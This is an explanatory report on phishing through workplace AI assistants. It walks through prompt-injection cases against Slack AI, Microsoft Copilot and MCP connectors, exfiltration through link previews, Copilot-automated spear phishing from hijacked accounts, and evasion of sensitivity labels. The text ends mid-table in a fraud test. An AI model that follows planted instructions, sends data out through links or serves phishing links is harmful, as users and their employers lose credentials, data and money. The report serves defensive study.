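# Phishing from Trusted Accounts and the Security of AI Assistants in Workplace Messaging Software

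## How workplace AI assistants read messages, and why internal phishing works

Phishing is sending messages that trick people into giving up a password, opening a harmful file or sending money to the wrong account. The familiar kind comes from a stranger, and many office workers have been trained for years to distrust odd emails from unknown addresses. *Insider phishing* reaches an employee from inside the workplace, through a colleague's account, another member of the same chat workspace, or the company's own AI assistant.

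The widely used workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams, and Microsoft's email program Outlook, now include assistants built on large language models, which write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. An employee can ask an assistant to summarize the morning's messages or find a decision someone made last spring, and some assistants can also send messages. To do any of this, the assistant has to read text that other people wrote, and some of those people may be dishonest.

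### One question, from search to answer

Suppose Dana, who works in sales, asks the assistant how to claim back the price of a train ticket. The language model behind the assistant has no information about her employer's expense rules. Slack's engineering post *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* explains that the company decided against training models on customers' messages because it could not give strong enough guarantees that data would stay within each customer's workspace. The software therefore looks up relevant messages when Dana asks her question and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

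The search runs under Dana's own permissions. Slack fetches messages using the asking user's access control list, the record of what that person may open, so the assistant never finds anything that Slack's ordinary search would hide from Dana. Microsoft describes the same rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs. To answer a question, Copilot gathers material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the emails, chats and documents in a customer's *tenant* (the customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud), and reaches only what the signed-in person may see.

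Search depends less on exact words than it once did. Microsoft also indexes text by meaning, so a memo headed "travel costs" can turn up even though Dana wrote "train ticket", and Slack ranks its results with its own models. Search also covers more text than before. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* describes extending it to Google Drive and to GitHub, where programmers keep code, once an administrator and the user have both agreed. The added sources are useful to Dana, but an outsider may have left text in any of them.

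The software then copies the best passages into the prompt. The developer's standing instructions, Dana's question and these passages together form the *context window*, which is all the text the model has when it writes its answer. When Slack summarises a channel, for example, it sends the model a prompt containing the messages and instructions for summarising them. The model writes an answer, perhaps with a link to the claim form and citations to the source messages. In Slack, only Dana sees this answer. Slack presents this as a privacy protection, and it is one, but it also means that no colleague will see the answer and notice if something is wrong with it.

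### Why a model can mistake a message for an order

A language model receives the context window as a single sequence of *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the developer, the user or a search. Developers train models to follow instructions from the developer and user, and to treat search results only as information. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in search results but does not rule it out. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of, or in addition to, those of its user or developer.

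Programmers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Websites can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, in a form that the database cannot run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and does not handle data and instructions separately. Prompt injection may therefore never go away as SQL injection largely has. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that always carries some risk of being tricked into using its privileges for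 someone who has fewer.

In the early examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later retrieve for somebody else. They tested it on Bing's GPT-4-based chat service and on applications they had built. In one test, the Bing assistant in a browser's sidebar followed instructions on a web page that were invisible to human visitors. Greshake and colleagues also listed emails to AI-equipped mail programs as a delivery route, and fraud as a likely use. They warned that a model might recommend a phishing site as trustworthy, and that people with no experience of such attacks might believe a search tool where they would have doubted an email. They did not test this prediction on users.

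Since then researchers have tried to measure how well models keep instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to one part or the other, and a model scores well if it follows that instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The test produces a score because models separate the two only to a degree, whereas a database reliably keeps commands apart from a properly separated form field.

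*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the labels a model uses (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and output from a tool such as a search). They then trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they gave it text that sounded like a user's request but carried the tool label, the classifier put the chance that this was user text at 87.6% for one model, and the chance that it was tool output at 9.3%, so style had more influence than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering) give away data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion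 was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

AI assistants don't follow every instruction that appears in an email. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2% of trials, and the remaining model followed it in 26%. They attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks, and cite other work in which human attackers who adapted their wording had success rates near 100% against models with excellent test scores. An attacker who can send a thousand emails, or rewrite one a hundred times, can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

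### What the permission check leaves out

The assistant can retrieve anything Dana has permission to read, regardless of who wrote it, including a stranger's email in Dana's mailbox. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, finds traditional access control weak against indirect injection because an attacker with no special rights can put instructions into a low-classification document, and the model may still act on them when a search retrieves it. The software adds to the risk by automatically putting retrieved documents into the prompt, where, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes, the model may mistake them for trusted context. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that a post in a public Slack channel the victim had never joined could enter the same context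 window as the victim's private messages.

The check is still useful because it keeps the payroll file out of Dana's answers and out of reach of anyone who plants instructions in Dana's mailbox. It protects less when the planted text reaches the assistant of someone who can open more files, such as a finance director.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, gives a rule of thumb for when planted text endangers data. The danger arises when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data out (*exfiltration*). An assistant that reads a person's mailbox has the first two by design. The third is easier to overlook because a link is enough. A web address can contain data, and when someone clicks the link, the browser sends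 the whole address to the server it names. Willison notes that software makers have fixed most reported flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way out. After such a fix, the untrusted text and the private data still share a context window.

Phishing doesn't require the whole trifecta. If planted text gets the assistant to show a link to a false login page, the attacker doesn't need anything in Dana's files, because Dana will type the password in. The trifecta is a good guide to data theft, but understanding phishing also requires looking at what people will believe from an assistant.

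### Five stages of an attack

An attack through an assistant has to succeed at each of five stages. Suppose a fraudster emails Dana's department a fake travel newsletter with one paragraph addressed to any AI system that reads it.

1. *Entry.* The fraudster's text gets into a place that the assistant searches. Here that takes nothing more than Dana's email address.
2. *Retrieval.* Dana asks about train tickets. The search finds the newsletter, which is about travel costs, and the software copies it into the context window. The fraudster had to guess what someone would ask, though a search by meaning forgives a rough guess.
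3. *Obedience.* The model treats the paragraph as an instruction and writes that Dana's expenses account has lapsed.
4. *Outcome.* The answer shows a link for renewing the account, which leads to a copy of the company's login page. In other attacks the outcome is a theft of data, or a message that the assistant sends in the user's name.
5. *Misplaced trust.* Dana enters the password, since the warning came from the company's own software in reply to Dana's own question.

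Some data thefts exploit a program's list of approved web addresses rather than a person's trust. The program fetches an address because it is on the list, without anyone clicking. These attacks are called *zero-click*, while attacks that require the victim to click a single link are called *one-click*.

### Lateral phishing: what hijacked accounts show about trust

People trusted messages from inside their company long before AI assistants existed, and attackers have exploited that trust through *lateral phishing*, which is phishing sent from a hijacked account to the account owner's colleagues or contacts. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) is the largest early study. It examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All 92 were customers of Barracuda Networks, an email security company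 that worked with the researchers. The researchers drew 23 of them from customers that had already reported lateral phishing and sampled the other 69 at random from the whole customer list.

They found 1,902 lateral phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts in 33 organisations. Those 33 include the 23 chosen for their history, so the random sample of 69 is the better guide to how common the problem was. Ten of the 69, or about 14%, had at least one incident in seven months. Twenty of the 33 had two or more hijacked accounts sending phishing. Only about one in 1,500 mailboxes was found sending phishing, even with the 23 included, but that figure leaves out accounts whose phishing went undetected and those where an intruder only read the mail.

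One might expect someone with the run of a colleague's mailbox to study it and write something personal. Few did. Only 7% of incidents used content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and most messages announced either a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues had no record of what the attackers had looked up, so they inferred how each had chosen recipients from who got the emails:

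| How the attacker appears to have chosen recipients | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|
| Many people with little connection to the account | 63 |
| At least a third of the addresses its owner had recently written to | 44 |
| Colleagues across the whole organisation | 39 |
| Other organisations in the same industry | 2 |
| No clear pattern | 6 |

Of the 107 hijacked accounts that got at least one reply, attackers used 27 to assure doubtful recipients that the account's owner had sent the message and that it was safe to open. In 30 accounts, attackers deleted the traces from the mailbox within seconds so that the owner would not notice. Asking a colleague "did you really send this?" is therefore sound advice only if the question goes through a channel the intruder does not control.

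Ho and colleagues had no data on which recipients gave up their passwords, so they estimated how often internal phishing worked by looking for chains. In a chain, an employee received phishing from a colleague's account, and the employee's own account then sent out closely related phishing, usually within two days. By this test, 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to at least 23 further hijackings. The median rate was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the most efficient attacker gained one for every 26. The method could overcount, because an attacker who already held both accounts could produce the same pattern. It probably undercounts by more, because it misses every victim whose account the attacker never used for more phishing and every victim at another organisation.

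Ho and colleagues built a detector that used little beyond the emails themselves. It weighed how many people a message went to and how unusual that group was, whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases typical of phishing, and how rarely visited the linked site was. On test data it caught 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), 49 of which no employee had reported. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but real attacks are so rare that more than three in four of its alerts were false. Ho and colleagues warn that the known incidents lean towards mass mailings, which are the easiest to notice. The detector might do much worse against a careful message to two people.

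For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with the security team of a large public university to send simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. When the email appeared to come from the recipient's own supervisor, about 21.5% clicked the link and 10.9% entered data. When it appeared to come from an employee the recipient did not know, under 5% clicked and about 1% entered data. The supervisor's email was about professional development and the unknown colleague's was a job offer, so some of the gap may be due to the subject. In both cases, emails written by GPT-4 and by a communications professional got similar click rates, with no significant difference. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire about their reasons, and they agreed most strongly that the internal address had influenced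 them (4.77 out of 5). The sample is small, but some of these volunteers had checked the sender and looked for spelling mistakes, as they had been trained to do, and found nothing wrong.

These rates are higher than one hijacking per 542 colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. The university's emails skipped the spam filters, and some used a real working relationship. Most of the 2018 attackers sent generic notices in bulk, and Ho and colleagues counted a success only when the new victim's account was then used to attack others. The university figures are closer to what a patient intruder could achieve.

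More recent figures come from companies that sell security products. Barracuda's analysis of data from January 2026 reports that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover a month, and that intruders used 14% of hijacked accounts to send spam or other harmful content. This can't be compared with the 14% from 2018, which is a share of organisations. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that attackers got in through phishing in 40% of incidents in 2025, and that they increasingly used one hijacked account to phish the next person, inside the organisation or at a partner firm. It also describes attackers who abused Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature meant for printers and scanners, to send emails that looked internal without hijacking an account. Both employees and filters examined these emails less closely than mail from outside.

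### Three sources of insider phishing

Insider phishing can start with a dishonest member of the workspace, a hijacked account, or an assistant that repeats an outsider's text. A dishonest member signs in as themselves and posts where they are allowed to, so identity checks find nothing wrong. With a hijacked account, someone else posts under the owner's name. This leaves traces that a company can look for, such as a sign-in from an unusual place or a sudden mailing to hundreds of people, and the owner can disown the message once someone reaches them.

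An assistant that repeats an outsider's text leaves fewer traces of that kind. No one has stolen an account, and the fraudster may never have had one. The outsider's name may not appear in the assistant's answer to the employee's question unless a citation leads back to the planted message. Dana has no colleague to call. Most of the signals in Ho and colleagues' detector are also missing, since an answer on one person's screen has no list of recipients that could look unusual. Software could still detect the rarely visited link if it checks the links in an assistant's answers.

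## Slack AI in August 2024 and the phishing link planted in a public channel

On August 20, 2024, PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI features in other companies' software, published demonstrations of two attacks on Slack AI, the assistant that answered questions about a workspace's messages. Each began with a post in a public channel whose only member was the attacker. In the first, Slack AI showed a user a link that carried a secret out of that user's private channel. In the second, a user asked what a manager had written that day and got a phishing link. Slack (2024) announced a patch the next day and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

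### From a public post to a private key

The secret was an API key, a string of characters that one program uses like a password to sign in to another. A developer had saved it in a private Slack channel with no other members, the way people email notes to themselves.

The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, a new public channel and one message. Any member may create a public channel, but other people would find this one only by searching for it. Large workspaces have more public channels than their members can keep track of, so one more was unlikely to attract attention.

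Retrieval began when the developer asked Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searched the developer's own channels and public channels the developer had never joined. The attacker's message opened with the same key's name, which made it look like a good match. The context window now held Slack's standing instructions, the developer's question, the private message with the real key, and the attacker's message.

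The model then followed the instructions in the attacker's message, which were to reply with an error notice and a link, and to copy the real key into the link's address. The attacker didn't need access to the private channel, because Slack's software had fetched the private message under the developer's permissions.

The developer saw a loading error with a link to "reauthenticate", meaning sign in again. The link's address contained the key, which was visible only to someone who hovered over the link. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server, which recorded it in its log.

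The attack then relied on the user trusting a request to sign in again, which looked routine because workplace software makes such requests all the time. The login page didn't need to be convincing, because clicking the link was enough to give away the key, even if the user found the page odd and closed it at once.

PromptArmor claimed that attackers could steal anything a user puts in a private channel, but it demonstrated the theft of only one API key, using a planted message that named the key's service. The wider claim is a plausible inference from the search results, which also included other messages about API keys and so suggested that an attacker might not have to name the secret. PromptArmor did not demonstrate this. Willison, writing the same day, also treated the key as only an example and worried more about how many chances an attacker has to plant such text.

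### A question about the manager's messages

In the second demonstration, the attacker used Slack AI to deliver a phishing link rather than to steal data from a private channel. The attacker again posted in a public channel with one member, but this time the message referred to a particular person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI for that person's messages, the answer contained the same invitation to sign in again, with a link to the attacker's site.

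An attacker can more easily predict the question that will retrieve a phishing message than one that will expose a key, because stealing a key requires guessing that someone has stored one and will ask for it. For phishing, the attacker needs to know only a manager's name and can guess that employees will ask what that manager said today. PromptArmor noted that an attacker could target an executive by naming someone who reports to that executive.

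If the attacker had sent the link in a direct message, it would have carried the sender's name, and the victim might have wondered why this colleague was writing about a login. Slack AI's answer had no such name at the top and arrived when the victim was waiting for information. How much this helps an attacker is uncertain, since PromptArmor reported no test on real employees, and Bethany and colleagues' experiment covered only emails.

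### Why checking the citation was not enough

Slack AI's answers included numbered citations linking to the source messages, which a suspicious user could check. In the theft of the key, the only citation linked to the developer's own private channel. Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, although that message had supplied the whole wording of the answer. The message was also missing from the first page of search results, so the developer would have had to look through later pages to find it.

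In the second demonstration, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the citation behaviour "fairly stochastic", meaning it seemed to vary by chance. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often a citation goes missing, and PromptArmor did not explain why one was missing.

The missing citation made the attack harder to detect because the citation that did appear was reassuring. A developer who followed it would have found the genuine key in a message they had written themselves. A security team that investigated later would have started from that same message instead of the attacker's.

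Slack has since become more cautious about citations. It used to tell customers on its security help page that results "include citations" to the source message, but now says that responses "may include" them. Stanford University IT advises people who use Slackbot, the assistant now built into Slack, to check the source citations before making critical decisions. This helps catch poor summaries but is less reliable against planted text. A citation to an unfamiliar channel is a reason for suspicion, but other text may have shaped the answer even when the cited channel is familiar.

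### Files from outside the company

On August 14, 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to draw on files as well as messages. This mattered because files often come from strangers. An outsider could send an employee a PDF that contains instructions in white text on a white page. The employee, seeing an ordinary document, might upload it to Slack for colleagues to read. The attacker's instructions would then be in Slack, even though the attacker never had an account there.

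PromptArmor finished its tests before the change and did not try this, but it considered the attack highly likely to work. It suggested that administrators restrict Slack AI's access to files until Slack had dealt with the problem. Greshake and colleagues' test with invisible text on a web page was a precedent, but nobody had shown the same thing in Slack. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that a representative of Salesforce, Slack's owner, did not answer a question about files. Slack's public statements on the patch don't mention files either.

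### The dispute between PromptArmor and Slack

PromptArmor and Slack exchanged messages for less than a week. On August 15, Slack asked for more information, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it meant to publish. They exchanged another question and answer on August 16. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It explained that any workspace member can search public channels without joining them and said, "This is intended behavior." PromptArmor published the next day, arguing that customers needed to know so they could change their settings, especially now that Slack AI could read files. It also praised Slack's security team for answering promptly and trying to understand the problem.

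Slack was right about the search, which returned only what the victim had permission to read. The problem came afterward, when the model followed the instructions in the attacker's post. Willison took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

A simpler explanation for the misunderstanding may be that Slack's reviewers relied on the citation to work out where the answer had come from. Slack replied that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel "as shown in the reference". In PromptArmor's published screenshots of the key theft, the citation leads to the private channel instead, so the video may have shown a different run.

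Slack patched the flaw on the day PromptArmor published. It said that "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an existing account in the same workspace could phish other users for certain data. In a fuller statement, quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack's spokesperson said the patch would stop attackers from exploiting the issue and that Slack would notify customers if it later found unauthorised access. Slack did not explain what it had changed, so customers could not tell whether it had altered which messages the assistant retrieves, how the model receives them, or which links may appear in an answer. SC Media noted that Slack did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm that the two were describing the same issue, although the dates and details match.

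PromptArmor and Slack largely agreed on the facts. Both of PromptArmor's demonstrations required an account in the workspace and a click by the victim. The companies disagreed about how reassuring those requirements were.

Needing an account in the workspace is a serious obstacle for an attacker at a firm of twenty people who know one another, but less of one at a company with thousands of employees and contractors, any of whom might be dishonest or have their account hijacked. Ho and colleagues counted hijacked email accounts, not Slack ones, but PromptArmor pointed to earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter. An intruder with a junior employee's account can normally read only what that employee can read. This flaw gave the same intruder a way to get data from other people's private channels, which is a good reason to think Slack's description was too mild.

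The need for a click is a better argument for Slack's side. The attacker had to wait for someone to ask a suitable question, the search had to retrieve the planted message, and the model had to follow its instructions. Even then, the victim could ignore the link.

### How link previews can remove the click

When someone posts a link in Slack, a small preview of the page usually appears below it. To make the preview, Slack's servers visit the address and collect the page's title and picture. Programmers call this *unfurling*. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024), published the day after PromptArmor's report, pointed out a danger of unfurling that was new to Willison.

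Slack can leak private text when its servers request a link's address to create a preview, which Slack calls unfurling. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, gives the example of a chatbot that can read websites and post in Slack. A web page contains instructions for the chatbot to write a link and add part of the earlier conversation to its address. When the chatbot posts the link, Slack fetches the preview, and the private text reaches the attacker's server as part of the requested address, without anyone clicking the link. According to Slack's documentation, as quoted by Rehberger, Slack unfurls all links posted by users and apps by default. A developer can prevent this by switching off two settings, one for ordinary links and one for images and other media, whenever the app posts a message.

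PromptArmor's attacks on Slack AI put a link in an answer on the victim's screen, and the key left Slack only when the victim clicked it. The attacks did not use unfurling, Slack's automatic link previews. Previews become a problem when an AI system posts messages in Slack, because generating a preview can request the link without a click.

In 2025 Rehberger demonstrated the problem in software already in use. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* examines a Slack connector from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. It let an assistant read and post Slack messages but did not turn off previews.

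In one test, a user asked Claude's desktop program to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contained instructions to fetch the latest message from one Slack channel and post it inside a link in a different, private channel. Slack's request for a preview of the link then sent the message to Rehberger's server. In a second test, a programmer asked Claude's coding assistant to look at a source file. The file contained instructions, written in invisible characters, to open a separate file of passwords and keys and send out its contents in the same way.

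Data can leak this way even if an administrator limits the connector to posting in a single private channel, because the preview request goes outside the company even if the message doesn't. With that limit in place, a user might reasonably stop checking each message, since only colleagues would see it. Most AI programs ask for the user's approval before they use a tool, but Rehberger suspects that many people gradually switch off these approval requests as they get used to good results.

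Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 27, 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later with no plan to repair it, and Rehberger could not tell whether his report had prompted this. People were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week, although far fewer may have been using it. Rehberger rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10. The US government's vulnerability database, in NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), lists a score of 9.3, which came from the security firm VulnCheck, not the government's own analysts.

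In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported the same weakness in a newer product, OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw was exposed by default when used with Telegram. PromptArmor set up a website where people could test their own combination of agent and app. PromptArmor also wants messaging companies to let customers turn off previews for individual chats, so that an agent could have a safer channel of its own.

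In *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, updated in April 2026, Kemple, who works for Slack, sensibly tells developers to request as few permissions as possible and administrators to require approval for every new app. But the post does not mention previews, and its suggested policy, which has three levels of permission, puts posting messages in the lowest-risk level, which a company would always allow. That rating is fair for an app that only announces lunch menus but too low for an AI agent that also reads private messages and strangers' documents, because each message the agent posts can carry data out of the company.

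### Slack's search rules in 2026

Slack's AI features still search public channels that the user has never joined, and the user's permissions still set the limits. For apps made by other companies, Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* gives narrower limits that depend on where the user calls the app:

| Where the user calls the app | What the app can search |
|---|---|
| A public channel | Public channels |
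| A private channel or group direct message | That conversation and the workspace's public channels |
| A channel shared with another organisation | That channel only |
| A program outside Slack | Public channels, plus any private channels and direct messages that the administrator and the user have opened to it |

These limits reduce what an attack could steal. An employee who calls an app in a public channel won't expose a private conversation, even if the app has permission to read it elsewhere. But the second row still allows private messages and a stranger's public post to appear in the same set of results, which is the combination PromptArmor used in 2024.

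Slack also bars guests in a workspace from using these AI apps, but this does not limit whose messages the search can find. The search can also return messages from channels shared with other organisations, so someone at a supplier or customer could plant text for an assistant to find without an account in the victim's workspace, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this in Slack.

Slack still includes files in AI answers by default, though administrators can restrict this. For Slackbot, they can choose between all shared files and only those that people have uploaded. Slackbot searches the web only if an administrator allows it. Administrators who allow it can also turn on a separate setting that warns people before they open a web result.

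### Filters on questions and links

Slack now protects its AI features with what it calls *guardrails*. According to its guide, these include "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, filtering of web addresses to prevent phishing, and content safety filters. The address filter is the most relevant to the 2024 attacks. If it recognises and removes a suspicious link, the attack fails even after the model has followed the planted instructions. Slack doesn't explain in the guide how the filter identifies suspicious addresses or how often it is wrong.

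By default, the content safety filters are supposed to block prompt attacks. An administrator can turn them off, for instance if they interfere with legitimate searches for security information, without disabling the other guardrails. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes these filters as analysing users' queries, which would catch an employee who types an attack into Slackbot. A filter that examined only the query would have missed the attack in PromptArmor's demonstrations, because the victim's query was innocent and the attack was in a message that the search retrieved.

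Slack also runs its language models without outbound network access, so a model can't contact an attacker's server by itself. The restriction is useful, but in 2024 the victim's browser, not the model, sent out the stolen key.

### Slackbot's outside connections

Slackbot can now use MCP to reach items in other companies' services, such as a contract in DocuSign or a task in the project tracker Jira. Slack tells customers that no outside server enters a workspace without an administrator's explicit approval. But *Admin approval for apps with MCP servers*, in Slack's developer documentation, explains that in workspaces that do not require approval for apps, members can install one themselves after viewing a screen that lists its permissions and outside servers. An employer that wants an administrator to approve every outside server has to make sure app approval is turned on.

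The first release of these connections could only read data. Slack promised that once Slackbot could change or delete things through them, the user would have to confirm each action. In July 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced that the connections were generally available and that Slackbot could update customer records. By default, Slack allows Slackbot to create and update records in a connected Salesforce system, within limits that administrators can set. People who work on shared documents with Slackbot can already skip repeated approvals, unless an administrator removes that option. Fewer interruptions make the assistant more pleasant to use, but each confirmation also gives users a chance to notice an action they did not ask for.

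Outside assistants such as Claude and Perplexity can also connect to Slack through its own MCP server, which lets them search a workspace and send messages to any kind of conversation. Slack warns developers to think carefully before using other MCP servers alongside it. An assistant might read a stranger's web page through one connection and a private channel through another, and then be able to post what it found.

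More of these assistants now work in shared channels. In June 2026 Anthropic launched an agent that takes part in Slack group chats (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout*, 2026). Two months later Slack opened dedicated channels for coding agents from several companies. A whole team can watch and steer the work there, according to *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026). On December 3, *Salesforce and OpenAI launch ChatGPTforce* (Hale, 2026) reported that Salesforce was bringing more of ChatGPT into Slack.

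When an agent answers in a team channel, colleagues can see the answer too, and one of them may know that its claim about an expired login is false. The developer in PromptArmor's first demonstration saw the answer alone. But an answer posted in a channel is also a message, so Slack may fetch a preview of any link in it, and another assistant may retrieve it when someone later asks a question.

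## Copilot in the hands of someone who has taken over an account

An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can question the assistant directly, because it answers whoever is signed in. Its answers can draw on everything the employee is allowed to open. This doesn't require prompt injection, unlike the Slack AI attacks, which needed a planted message because the attacker could not question the victim's assistant. Permission checks don't stop the intruder because they check the account, not the person using it.

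### LOLCopilot

Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated how an attacker could misuse Copilot after taking over an account at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2024. He released LOLCopilot, a tool that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot to write phishing emails from the hijacked account. The tool's name plays on "living off the land", jargon for attacking an organisation with software it already has.

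Zenity Labs' *Phishing is Dead, Long Live Spear Phishing* illustrates the method with the account of an invented employee, Kris. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person.) The intruder first asks Copilot who Kris works with most, and Copilot lists Jane Smith and an account called Admin. The intruder then asks for their email addresses and their latest exchanges with Kris. The exchanges show that Jane is waiting for Kris to send a file of company guidelines. Copilot also lists who else was copied in, which adds a whole team to the possible targets. Copilot then drafts the reply to Jane, and the intruder attaches a harmful file with the name she is expecting and sends it.

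LOLCopilot automates these steps. Zenity Labs had already found a way to use Copilot from a command line, so the tool could simply script the same questions, collect the drafts and send them to one collaborator after another. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* adds that Copilot learns the account owner's writing style from the mailbox. Another part of the tool gathers background on the owner, including important documents and emails about password resets.

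Jane expected this attachment and knew who would send it, so the wariness employees learn toward unexpected attachments did not apply. Few of the attackers in Ho and colleagues' study put in this much effort. Zenity Labs did not report testing how many real employees would open the file.

### Evading the labels on sensitive documents

Zenity marks three of the talk's demonstrations as "post-compromise", meaning that they start from a hijacked account. Two show the spear phishing, one by script and one by hand. In the third, an intruder used Copilot to get sensitive content past two Microsoft safeguards: data loss prevention, which blocks or records attempts to move confidential data, and sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", which companies attach to documents.

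Copilot was supposed to carry a document's sensitivity label over to any answer based on it. In the Black Hat slides for *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury points out that companies don't label everything and that Teams messages never had labels. Zenity describes the intruder reading sensitive content "without leaving a trace".

Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, reports that Bargury got Copilot to reveal information the user had no permission to view. Zenity's own description is narrower, since it concerns safeguards on what happens to sensitive content and does not mention files the account could not open. Even the narrower claim is a problem for investigators, who need to know what an intruder has read.

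### The demonstrations that needed no hijacked account

Some press coverage conflated the two halves of the talk. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) presents LOLCopilot as a tool for prompt injection and gives as an example an email that changes a bank account number in Copilot's answer. Zenity's materials list the tool and the email attack separately, and an employer would have to defend against them differently.

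After the spear-phishing demonstration, Bargury's slides still listed two failures. He had found no way in from outside the company and no way to get data out. In the slides, he then imagined a chief executive who accepts the risk because it is "only internal after all". He spent much of the rest of the talk on attacks from outside.

Such an attack could begin with an email or with a message in Teams, which lets people in different organisations write to each other. According to the slides, Copilot read outsiders' Teams messages and did not distinguish them from internal ones, so a stranger using the name Kris Smith could pass for the real Kris.

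In the first of the three outside attacks, an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details. The search retrieved the attacker's email, and Copilot followed the instructions in it and answered with the attacker's account number. In the second, an employee asked about an administration page and Copilot sent them to a phishing site. In the third, Copilot looked for sensitive data and sent it out through Bing web searches. Bargury calls these attacks "remote copilot execution", after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's computer. All three required the attacker to guess what an employee would ask.

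In the bank fraud, Bargury's planted email also controlled Copilot's citation, so the false account number appeared with a reference to a genuine company file. In the Slack AI demonstrations, by contrast, chance seemed to decide whether the answer cited the planted message. The email could control the citation because search results reached the model as plain text in its prompt, where an attacker's email could imitate them. An employee who checked that the cited file existed would have found it, and only opening it and comparing the account numbers would have exposed the fraud.

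### Microsoft's reply

Bargury told Microsoft about his findings privately. Phillip Misner, the company's head of AI incident detection and response, replied that the risks of misusing AI after a break-in "are similar to other post-compromise techniques". Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) quotes Misner as adding that monitoring and protecting accounts helps prevent or stop such behaviour.

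That is a fair answer to LOLCopilot. Copilot is meant to find a colleague's last email and draft a reply in the user's own style, so there was no obvious flaw to patch. But it doesn't address the attacks from outside, which began before anyone's account had been taken over. Lazzaro reports that Microsoft was working with Bargury on those attacks. Bargury praised the company's efforts and told Schwartz that his team had found ten separate security mechanisms in Copilot.

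In 2024 Bargury knew of no ready-made product that could find hidden instructions in a company's data. He thought Microsoft's tools, which analysed user behaviour, might detect a burst of Copilot conversations but would miss a single well-aimed message.

Such monitoring is more likely to detect LOLCopilot, which sends Copilot the same questions about each collaborator in turn. Zenity Labs recommends watching for unusual automated use of Copilot, looking for repetitive patterns in its conversations, and blocking known hacking tools. An intruder who types five questions by hand would be harder to detect because they would leave much less of a pattern.

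### Barracuda's test of a complete fraud

In August 2026 Barracuda's security testers carried the idea through to a fraudulent payment. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* starts from a single employee account that the testers already controlled and ends with a transfer of $247,500 to the wrong bank account. The testers used Copilot at nearly every step:

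| Aim | What Copilot did | What the testers did | What could have given them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the break-in | Created a mailbox rule that sent sign-in alerts to the Deleted Items folder | Asked for the rule | A new rule that hides security alerts |
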